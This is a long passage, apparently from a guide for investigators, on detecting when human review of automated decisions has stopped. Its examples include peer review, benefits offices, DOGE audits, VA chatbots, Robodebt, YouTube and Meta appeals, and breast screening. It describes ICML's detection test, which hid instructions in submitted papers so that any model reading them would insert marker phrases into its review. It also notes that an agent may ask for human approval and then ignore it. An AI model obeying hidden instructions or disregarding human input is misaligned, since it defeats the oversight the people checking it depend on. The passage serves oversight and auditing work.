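Later studies classified whole reviews. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and reviews generated by a single language model, then applied it unchanged to reviews from later years. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) used a commercial detector made by Pangram, which also published the analysis.

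| Reviews | Source | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023, before ChatGPT | Liang and colleagues | 1.6% of sentences |
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | 10.6% of sentences |
| ICLR 2024 | Shen and Wang | 7.3% of reviews |
| ICLR 2025 | Shen and Wang | 20.0% of reviews |
| *Nature Communications*, 2025 | Shen and Wang | 12.3% of reviews |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | 21% of reviews |

The first row roughly indicates the error of the word-frequency method, since the true share should have been close to zero. Shen and Wang's detector flagged only 2 of 3,824 reviews from ICLR 2022 and 2023, so false alarms cannot explain the later rise. It may well miss text from other language models, and the researchers expect their figures to understate AI assistance. Pangram has a commercial interest in a high count, but its detector classified none of the ICLR 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated.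 It found some AI involvement in more than half of the ICLR 2026 reviews.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and argues from this that reviewers had delegated their judgement as well as their writing. That is plausible, but reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient even without it. A machine-written review also need not be bad. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rate AI reviews above expert human ones, but Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, disputes this. An investigator can no longer treat a detailed report as proof that a person read the paper.

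A randomised experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) suggests that review outcomes may give little sign of the change. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy allowing limited help from them. The policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. However, 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the experiment does not compare reviews written with AI against reviews written without it.

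### Reviewers who look without catching errors

Even when the data show that people open the files and spend time on them, automation bias may keep them from catching many errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of about 55% when the information needed to notice the automated system's mistake was available. It also describes how a radiologist whose software is nearly always right may drift from evaluating each scan to confirming the software's answer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, both experienced and inexperienced readers were significantly less accurate.

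The problem is harder to see with AI agents that ask a person to approve each action. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trivial monitoring" for an arrangement in which the person can only let the system proceed or stop it. This leaves no corrections or written reasons for an investigator to examine. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the person has stopped checking, since most of the agent's proposed actions may be sound.

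The investigator can compare approval times, since a person who approves a one-line command and a 300-line program equally quickly is probably not reading the program. The investigator should also find out whether the user set the agent to approve some actions automatically, because a log could then record approvals that nobody gave. Chiodo and colleagues add that a system might ask for human input and ignore it, so the investigator should check that a refusal stops the action.

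### Test cases for reviewers still in post

If reviewers are still at work, an organisation can give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch. In its *Human review* guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

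A few test cases are enough to detect a missing check. Suppose the benefits office slips ten wrongful refusals into the queue and the reviewers approve all ten. If their catch rate were 70%, the chance of approving all ten would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A weak check is harder to rule out, since reviewers who catch 20% of errors would miss all ten about 11% of the time. Measuring the catch rate takes more cases. If reviewers caught 35 out of 50 errors, the true rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%. The result applies only to errors like those in the test, and reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual. The office must withdraw each test file before a letter goes out.

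The flight-simulator studies are tests of this kind, and their 55% error rate corresponds to a catch rate of 45%. That figure cannot be used to estimate the rate in a benefits office, but it shows that trained people can miss more than half the errors they have the means to find.

When a planted error is caught, something must have examined the file, but it might have been another program rather than a person. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that ICML's organisers designed for this problem. They hid instructions in each submitted paper that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instructions were to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in the review. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

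The test identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Most models had followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in trials, but the test could catch only reviewers who gave the paper to a model and pasted in its answer. The test was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The 506 were about 3% of the conference's 17,000 reviewers, only some of whom were under the ban. Dudík's figure of 22.5% covers any use of a language model, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the test missed most of the people who broke the rule.

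## Finding out what the removed reviewers used to notice

Suppose the investigator has established that nobody in the benefits office reviews refusals any more, and has found an old procedures manual that describes the review in one sentence: a reviewer examines doubtful refusals and corrects any mistakes before a letter goes out. The office could reinstate that step and still not recover everything it lost, because the reviewers did a good deal that nobody had written down.

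### Checks outside the manual

Safety researchers call the official version of a job "work as imagined" and what people actually do "work as done". In practice, a reviewer who doubts an earnings figure may telephone the employer. Another may notice that the program has refused a dozen workers from one factory and suspect the factory's pay data. An experienced reviewer may know which programmer can fix such a fault and which clerk in the tax office will confirm it the same day.

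*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants, explains why the two differ. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including events that no written procedure covers. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, from automation to training and procedures.

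Suppose 1,900 of the reviewers' 2,800 corrections a year came from following the manual, and 900 from telephone calls and other steps the manual leaves out. Equally able replacements who did only what the manual describes would correct 1,900 of the 4,000 wrongful refusals, a catch rate of 47.5% instead of 70%.

Warnings do not appear in the count of corrections. If a reviewer's warning leads a programmer to fix a fault that would have caused 500 wrongful refusals a year, those refusals never happen, so nobody has to correct them. Without that warning, the program's error rate would have been 4.5% rather than 4%. After the reviewers leave, the next such fault may go unfixed. The error rate can therefore rise even if nobody changes the program, for instance because a large employer starts reporting pay differently.

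Reviewers who quietly correct the same mistake every week can also make a program look better than it is. Bainbridge describes a similar effect in machines, where automatic controls can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Managers who see only the corrected letters may conclude that the program is reliable and the reviewers are unnecessary.

### What each source can establish

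A source may show that the office required a check, that staff had the means to do it, that they did it, or that it found mistakes, but few sources show all four.

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | What they looked for, whom they called and what made them suspicious | Routine catches they have forgotten, habits they cannot describe, reliable numbers |
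| Job descriptions and training material | Which checks the office required or taught | Whether anyone did them, and checks that staff devised themselves |
| Access permissions | Which records reviewers could read, and whether they could change or stop a decision | Whether they used that access |
| Staffing and payroll dates | Who left and when, and the most time available for review | How people spent that time |
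| Workflow and software history | When a step disappeared or became automatic | Anything people did outside the software |
| Correspondence with other departments | Questions, warnings and sometimes the answers | Conversations and deleted messages |
| Reports that stopped appearing | What information someone used to collect, and until when | Whether anyone acted on it, or whether it moved elsewhere |

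Training material does not prove that a check took place. Defense One (2026) reported that when federal auditors asked the US Agriculture Department whether certain employees had received ethics training, the department supplied a presentation but no evidence of when, or whether, they had received the training. A completed form is better evidence, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

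Access permissions also need support from other sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, combined them when it reviewed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to modernise federal technology, and its teams received access to many agencies' systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examines what the team at the Treasury could do in three federal payment systems. The auditors read service tickets to learn what access officials had approved, inspected the accounts to see what access users actually had, and read logs to see what users had done. They then asked officials about inconsistencies and compared sworn statements from court cases.

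One employee could view, copy and print data in all three systems. Officials had also mistakenly given this person temporary permission to create, change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no evidence of any changes. The tickets alone would probably not have revealed the mistake. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO compared access forms with sign-in logs. The DOGE team had requested access to personnel systems, but GAO found no evidence that the team had entered them during the three months under review. Similarly, a benefits reviewer's permission to read tax records does not show that the reviewer ever opened one.

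Correspondence with legislators may also be worth requesting, because staff sometimes take their warnings outside the organization. In July 2026, a member of Congress said some employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had reported incorrect information from its claims-processing technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

### Reconstructing a lost check in the benefits office

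The investigator should talk to former reviewers at the start, before they forget more or become hard to find, and again once there are documents to discuss. Between those conversations, the investigator should first find out when the change happened. In the benefits office, payroll records show that ten reviewers left on 31 March, and the software history shows that two days later a programmer removed the queue where doubtful refusals had waited for review.

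Next, the investigator works out what the reviewers had the time and means to do. Ten people each working 1,600 hours a year have 16,000 hours between them, and the database shows their log-ins on 10,000 refusals, so they could have spent an average of up to 96 minutes on each refusal, long enough for a telephone call. Old account settings show that they could also read the tax office's earnings records, which the program cannot.

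The training slides cover names and dates but not earnings. The email archive contains 140 questions about claimants' earnings that reviewers sent to the tax office in their last year, and nobody has sent one since. A monthly list of employers with faulty pay data also stopped in April. Both changes may have an innocent explanation, such as a new database that the two offices share, so the investigator takes the emails to a former reviewer.

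The reviewer explains that a local cannery reports a whole season's pay as one sum. The program treats it as one month's income and rejects the worker for earning too much. Reviewers who recognised the cannery's name used to ask the tax office for the dates of the work. This is not in the slides because the reviewers had worked it out among themselves.

In 90 of the 140 cases, the tax office's reply contradicted the program's figure, so the reviewers learned of at least 90 wrong figures that year, and perhaps more by telephone. The investigator cannot calculate what share of the wrong figures the reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many cannery workers they missed. But the investigator now knows of a specific fault, how to find it and when the office stopped looking for it. Someone can pull this year's refusals of cannery workers and check them.

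Some of the loss may come after the date when the payroll shows the reviewers were removed. If two of the ten reviewers moved to the office's telephone line, they may still recognise a cannery worker's story and get the refusal reversed. Bainbridge reports a similar concern that plants were relying on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Some of the harm in the benefits office may begin only when those two reviewers retire.

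### Withheld records and records nobody made

An investigator who asks for a record and receives nothing needs to know whether someone is withholding it or it never existed. If someone is withholding it, the investigator may be able to use legal powers or get a copy elsewhere. The tax office, for example, has its own copies of the 140 emails. If the record never existed, the investigator has to find another source or newly measure what the record would have shown.

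GAO met refusals when it examined DOGE's access at six more agencies. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September after an 18-month audit, reports that DOGE teams at four of them had access to more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, staff and finances. Those four agencies did not give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access, including whether team members could view personal data or change records. The other two, VA and the Small Business Administration, did not tell GAO which systems were involved.

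*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it from GAO. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's general counsel denied that GAO could audit the agency at the request of a committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member). GAO replied that none of these objections affected its legal right to the information, and that it had routinely obtained such information before. *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that VA confirmed in June, after more than a year of requests, that it would not answer or explain why.

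It is hard to infer from an agency's refusal what its records contain. At the two agencies that had cooperated earlier, GAO found no evidence that anyone had used the access requested at the National Labor Relations Board, but it found that a Treasury employee had sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encryption or approval. The records at the other six agencies could contain evidence of similar problems or none.

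Sometimes an outsider cannot tell a withheld record from one that never existed. The published summary of GAO's *DOGE* gives an example from the Education Department, which supplied signed computer-security rules for five of its six DOGE team members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The department may have withheld that document, or the person may never have signed one. The cause was clearer at the Treasury, where one DOGE employee left without ever agreeing to the rules on protecting data after employment, so no court order could produce that agreement. FedScoop reports that GAO found the bureau needed an exit-interview process for people who leave unexpectedly.

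A missing record does not prove that nobody did the check. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an audit of the US tax agency, where managers and data scientists said they had checked the quality of the data behind its AI systems, but four of the five cases had no testing documents. The staff may well have done the work, but without documents an investigator has to rely on their memories to learn what they tested and how many problems they found.

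### VA's chatbots

VA runs hospitals as well as paying benefits, and its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found a large gap of this kind. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians can paste in patient information and ask for a draft medical note. Of 135 instructions staff had shared in an internal application, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes.

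VA had classed a similar note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, which meant testing it in advance, monitoring it and providing additional human oversight. It did not class the chatbots this way, and its leaders compared them to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a chatbot writes new text rather than finding existing pages. Relying on users also leaves much of the checking to the clinician who asked for the draft. If that clinician corrects a mistake before filing the note, the finished note may not show that the draft contained one.

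VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient without recording that a chatbot was involved. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet." VA also has no way to identify old notes that a chatbot helped write.

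The inspectors cite a study in which 1.5% of AI output in clinical documentation was false or fabricated, and 44% of those errors were major. They could not use these rates to estimate how many errors occur at VA, because VA cannot measure how often staff use the chatbots for clinical work. Nobody made the records they needed, and a new search with stronger legal powers would not find AI-related reports if the people who filed them never mentioned AI.

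VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had raised the risk in January, and the patient safety centre then planned to add an AI category. The category will help with future incidents, but staff cannot reliably sort the old ones into it. VA aims to act on all three of the review's recommendations by April 2027, including deciding what clinical uses to permit and whether to apply the high-impact safeguards.

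Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that people involved in this plan have left. The under secretary who signed VA's response in May resigned effective July. Charles Worthington, the chief AI officer, had already announced his departure in March, as Nextgov's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026) reported. VA's response assigns the work to offices and working groups rather than named individuals, so the successors of those who left inherit it. The departures may make it harder to learn later how VA weighed the risks, but they do not show that the fixes will fail.

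### Whether anyone can list everything that was lost

The cannery example went well because a former reviewer could explain the emails. Memory will often be less helpful. If ten reviewers make 2,800 corrections a year, each makes 280, or more than one every working day. Years later, a reviewer may remember the woman whom the program confused with her dead sister, but few of the people whose wages it added up wrongly. Routine errors like wage averaging, Michigan's most common mistake, are easy to forget.

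Bainbridge notes that people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory better when they use it often, and that they may report some kinds of error more readily than others. Reviewers may remember a mistake they saw every week as a rule of thumb, even if they have forgotten the individual cases. They are most likely to have forgotten a mistake that came up twice a year and never drew much attention. Former staff may also remember a wrong override as a success, and people who lost their jobs have a reason to believe their work mattered.

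Some of what the reviewers knew is tacit, meaning they could use it but would struggle to put it into words. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, people's criteria changed as they graded examples, so a former reviewer asked for the rules may recite the manual. In Bainbridge's example of knowledge that depends on the work at hand, operators about to take manual control of a plant might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing.

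The investigator can partly get around this by giving former reviewers real files, asking them to work through them aloud, and noting where they stop reading, what they would look up, and whom they would call. A reviewer who never thought to mention the cannery may reach for the telephone when they see its name. The method works only for patterns that appear in the chosen files, and it shows what reviewers would do now, which may differ from what they did under a manager's deadline.

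Interviewing reviewers separately helps show when the investigator is running out of new material. If the first reviewer describes twelve patterns, the second adds four, the third adds one and the fourth adds none, further interviews with this group will probably yield little. But all four may have forgotten the same pattern, or the only person who knew a pattern may be a colleague nobody can trace, so the seventeen patterns are a minimum. If the interviews produce no patterns, the investigator cannot tell whether the reviewers caught nothing or can no longer describe what they caught.

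## Signals that arrive from outside

If the former reviewers can no longer describe what they caught, the investigator can turn to sources outside the organisation. Claimants, tribunals, hospitals and reporters produce evidence of wrong decisions without being asked, and they often keep their own copies.

| Signal | Who produces it | How much it reaches | Usual delay | Errors that never produce it |
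|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | People who believe a decision harmed them | Often a few per cent of adverse decisions | Weeks or months | Benefits wrongly granted, and refusals whose victims don't notice or give up |
| Later outcomes | Events that a hospital, tax office or other body records | Sometimes most errors of one kind | Months or years | Errors with no visible consequence |
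| Incident reports | Staff or users who notice a fault | Only faults that somebody recognises | Hours to months | Failures that look like ordinary results |
| Journalism | Reporters, often starting from a victim or an insider | A handful of cases, sometimes the fault behind thousands | Months or years | Errors that no source will talk about |

### How an error becomes a complaint

To complain, a wrongly refused claimant has to receive the refusal letter, suspect a mistake, find out how to challenge it and think the effort worthwhile. If 90% receive the letter, half of those suspect a mistake, half of those find the right form and 40% of those send it, 9% of wrongly refused claimants complain.

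People who wrongly receive a benefit have little reason to complain. Suppose the office's old program wrongly refuses 4,000 people and wrongly pays 1,000, while its replacement wrongly refuses 1,000 and wrongly pays 6,000. Complaints would fall by three quarters even though wrong decisions would rise from 5,000 to 7,000, so a manager who judged the programs by complaints would choose the replacement.

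An appeal is more useful than a complaint because someone has to decide it, and that decision provides a label for the case. But claimants choose which cases to appeal, so the labeled cases may not be representative of all cases.

### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube lost much of its human review in the same months as Facebook, but it kept its appeals open. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless, rather than remove only as many as its remaining reviewers could handle. It openly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

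Tubefilter reports the total number of removals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports the appeals and their results.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
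| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The number of appeals is not very informative, since it rose roughly in step with removals. The success rate is a better clue. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

Successful appeals ÷ failed appeals = (wrongful removals ÷ correct removals) × (appeal rate after a wrongful removal ÷ appeal rate after a correct one)

In the first quarter, 41,000 appeals succeeded and 125,000 failed, a ratio of 0.33. In the second, 161,000 succeeded and 164,000 failed, a ratio of 0.98. If the last term in the equation stayed the same, the ratio of wrongful to correct removals tripled, which is consistent with YouTube's account of what it had done.

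The equation does not determine what share of removals were wrong in either quarter, because the appeals fit a rise in that share from 1% to about 3% as well as a rise from 10% to about 25%. Without any assumption about who appeals, the 161,000 reinstatements and 164,000 failed appeals prove only that between 1.4% and 98.6% of the second quarter's removals were wrong.

The mix of people appealing may also have changed, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against an uploader's channel, for most videos that it removed without human review. Uploaders who knew they had broken a rule then had less to gain from an appeal. If many of them stopped appealing, the success rate would have risen even with no increase in errors. This seems unlikely to explain all of a threefold change, but nobody can rule it out from the appeals.

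The company says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. Appeals restored 161,000 videos. The figures cover different sets of videos, but they suggest that appeals reversed only a small share of the mistaken removals that reviewers used to prevent.

### Robodebt and the warnings that stopped

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for almost five years even though its victims complained in large numbers and a tribunal repeatedly agreed with them. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023.

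Robodebt abolished the manual check in which compliance officers collected actual pay records from recipients and employers. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes the old procedure. Under it, officers could spread a year's earnings evenly over the year only after trying every possible way of getting the actual figures. The online system that started in July 2016 left recipients to find and enter the figures themselves, for periods up to six years back, and averaged the tax data if they did not. The department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 letters a week.

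Averaging a year's earnings across fortnights, like Michigan's averaging over quarters, fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns the student A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

Warnings about the scheme began before it started. A summary of the commission's findings by the Attorney-General's Department (2023) and a speech by a federal judge, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), show where the main warnings stopped.

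| When | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | In a test, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand | The department went on developing the scheme |
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation | Officials sent a Cabinet committee a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| May to June 2015 | About 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot did not respond, so their debts would rest on averaging | A manager stopped the written briefing to the department's head |
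| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers and then the department's head about her concerns | The commission found that the head failed to engage with them |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor mentioned the ruling in later cases |
| February to June 2017 | Consultants from PwC drafted a critical report | The department's head decided that they should not deliver it |

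Complaints took about five months to have an effect. They had risen so sharply by December 2016 that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry the following month. Some former recipients could not have complained at the start because the department sent the first notice to their old addresses and they never received it.

The inquiry criticised the system's fairness and usability but did not stop it. The commission found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. One of them first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then provided the advice along with a false assurance that officials had changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In July 2017, Meers and colleagues still called the debts accurate decisions on the information available to the department. The program calculated correctly, but from worse information than compliance officers used to collect. An outside inspector who tests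 decisions only against the organisation's own data can easily miss that difference.

The tribunal came closer to identifying the fault. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so about 79% questioned it. Like YouTube's 50%, this is not an error rate, because the people who appealed selected themselves. Terry Carney, the law professor who made the March 2017 ruling, gives a lower figure of 220 rulings against the scheme in a comment published by the University of Sydney (2023).

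But a tribunal also gives reasons, which can apply to cases it never hears. Carney ruled on one person's case, but the reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. An investigator who reads such a ruling knows which other files to check. According to the commission's report, as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly 880 people for every critical ruling.

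Hardly anyone outside the department knew about the rulings, because the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. If the department had challenged a ruling, the case would have gone to a second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018, one official advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions with significant legal or policy implications. Where a tribunal still keeps its decisions private, the investigator should ask both the tribunal and the organisation for them.

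Kyrou dates the end of the scheme to June 2020, five and a half years after the legal advice and three and a half years after the surge in complaints. In June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Later outcomes in breast screening

Some errors come to light even if nobody complains. When breast screening misses a tumour, the woman may develop symptoms, and the doctor who then diagnoses her does not rely on the mammogram reader's judgement. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next is due, or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

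The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test what happens when AI takes over part of the reading of mammograms. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, and total reading work fell by 44.3%, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

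Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
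| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The estimated ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result passed by a small margin and is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The news site ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which the trial did not establish. The trial does show that an organisation can remove much of a human check without a large rise in missed cases, at least when it designs the replacement carefully.

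The method is slow. The last women to join completed two years of follow-up in December 2024, and the results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. These counts exclude cancers that screening missed.

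Detecting a change this way also requires many cases. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, with roughly 53,000 women in each. A local programme that screens 10,000 women would have about 18. If the loss of a reader raised that by 20%, there would be three or four more, which could easily be due to chance.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses because some tumours grow only after the mammogram. They also do not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused illness. The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of 80, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found some of the extra tumours in time, and others may never have caused illness, but all of them count as successes in the sensitivity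 figure.

The benefits office could use tax records in a similar way. If it refused someone for earning too much, the next tax assessment may show that they earned very little. The same records can reveal people who were paid despite earning too much, an error that never shows up in complaints. They will not help with a refusal over a mistaken identity or a missing form. The office also has no control group, because it removed its reviewers from every case at once. It would have to compare this year's mismatches with those from earlier years, which is possible if the tax office kept its old files.

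### Someone who reads the output

An incident report depends on someone noticing that something has gone wrong, and few reports record how long that took. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded this for a personal assistant built on language models. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and writing daily digests, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, which had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

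A person reading the output caught about 70% of the incidents. Typical clues were a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents.

In the 13-hour case, the assistant answered every message with a code that another component deleted, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system had blocked access to the disk. It also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, and the system recorded their empty results as normal. In a third incident, a fault replaced the assistant's news input with error messages. A language model turned them into a confident report, which a careless reader could have believed, of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

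Wu later found that the system's own audit could not have fully prevented any of the first 15 incidents, though the checks added afterwards would stop 13 of them from recurring. In most cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of fault.

The 70% comes from one system with one human operator, who classified the incidents together with an AI assistant and may be unusually attentive, as Wu acknowledges. Tests were bound to score poorly, because any failure they caught early never became a silent incident. The study also could include only failures that someone eventually found. It omits any still undetected in June, so the longest delays may be well over 60 days.

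Wu was also in a better position than a benefits claimant. The owner of a personal assistant sees all its output every day and notices when today's digest is worse than yesterday's. A claimant sees only one letter, so the cannery workers might each think their refusal was an isolated mistake unless they compared letters at work.

### Journalism and repeated evidence

A reporter can collect and compare cases from people who have never met. Press coverage in December 2016 helped make Robodebt a public issue, more than a year after the debts began. But reporters choose cases for what they reveal, so their collections can't be used to estimate an error rate.

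News stories can also look like independent confirmation when they only repeat an earlier source. The Guardian's *Centrelink robo-debt program accused of enforcing 'illegal' debts* (2018) reported on an academic paper by Carney, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, reproduces the article. Although Carney's legal analysis was correct, an investigator who found the tribunal ruling, the paper, the article and the database entry could not count them as four independent confirmations, because all four rest on that analysis.

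### When a program decides the appeal

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from the New York Times. In one case, Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

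An automated appeal can make a failing system look accurate. Suppose 800 people appeal against the benefits office's refusals, and the program was wrong in 400 cases. An experienced official overturns 320 of those wrong refusals, so 40% of appeals succeed. The office then gives the appeals to a second program that reads the same file and makes most of the same mistakes. It overturns only 40, and the success rate falls to 5%. A manager could conclude from this that the original decisions had improved, although they are as bad as before. The success rate now depends mostly on how far the two programs agree.

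Meta disputes that its AI is worse than people. A spokesman said that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools, though they do suggest that the appeal process was failing some people. Even if the 13% figure is right, the new tools would wrongly ban 87,000 accounts where human staff would have wrongly banned 100,000, and the owners of those 87,000 accounts would need an appeal process that works.

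More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. The signatures are evidence of widespread distrust, but not of how many bans were wrong. Individual victims also try other channels. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

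An investigator who suspects that an appeal process has stopped working should also look for complaints to regulators and reporters. These will come disproportionately from people with a large following or a striking story. Someone with 200 followers who gives up after one automated refusal leaves only a rejected appeal, which looks the same in the data as one from a person who broke the rules.

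## What the system's own data can and cannot reveal

An office that no longer receives complaints or appeals still has the records its program creates, which list each claim's details, score, decision and date. An investigator can search these records for signs that the human check ended and, separately, for signs that the program now makes more mistakes.

### Monitoring without labels

Engineers who have no labels usually compare recent records with older ones.

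| What they compare | A change in the benefits office | Why it might be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Twice as many seasonal workers apply | The program handles seasonal pay correctly |
| Scores | The program rates more claimants as ineligible | More ineligible people are applying |
| Confidence | More claims score close to the borderline | The program still decides them correctly |
| Disagreement | A second program differs on 8% of claims instead of 3% | The second program has got worse |

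A common measure of such changes is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts records into groups and compares each group's share of the total then and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If seasonal workers rise from 10% of claimants to 20%, the PSI is 0.08, well below the 0.2 that firms commonly treat as a warning. But if the program wrongly refuses 22% of seasonal workers and 2% of everyone else, that shift raises its error rate from 4% to 6%. The PSI would also be 0.08 if the share of people applying by telephone rose from 10% to 20%, and that change might not affect a single decision.

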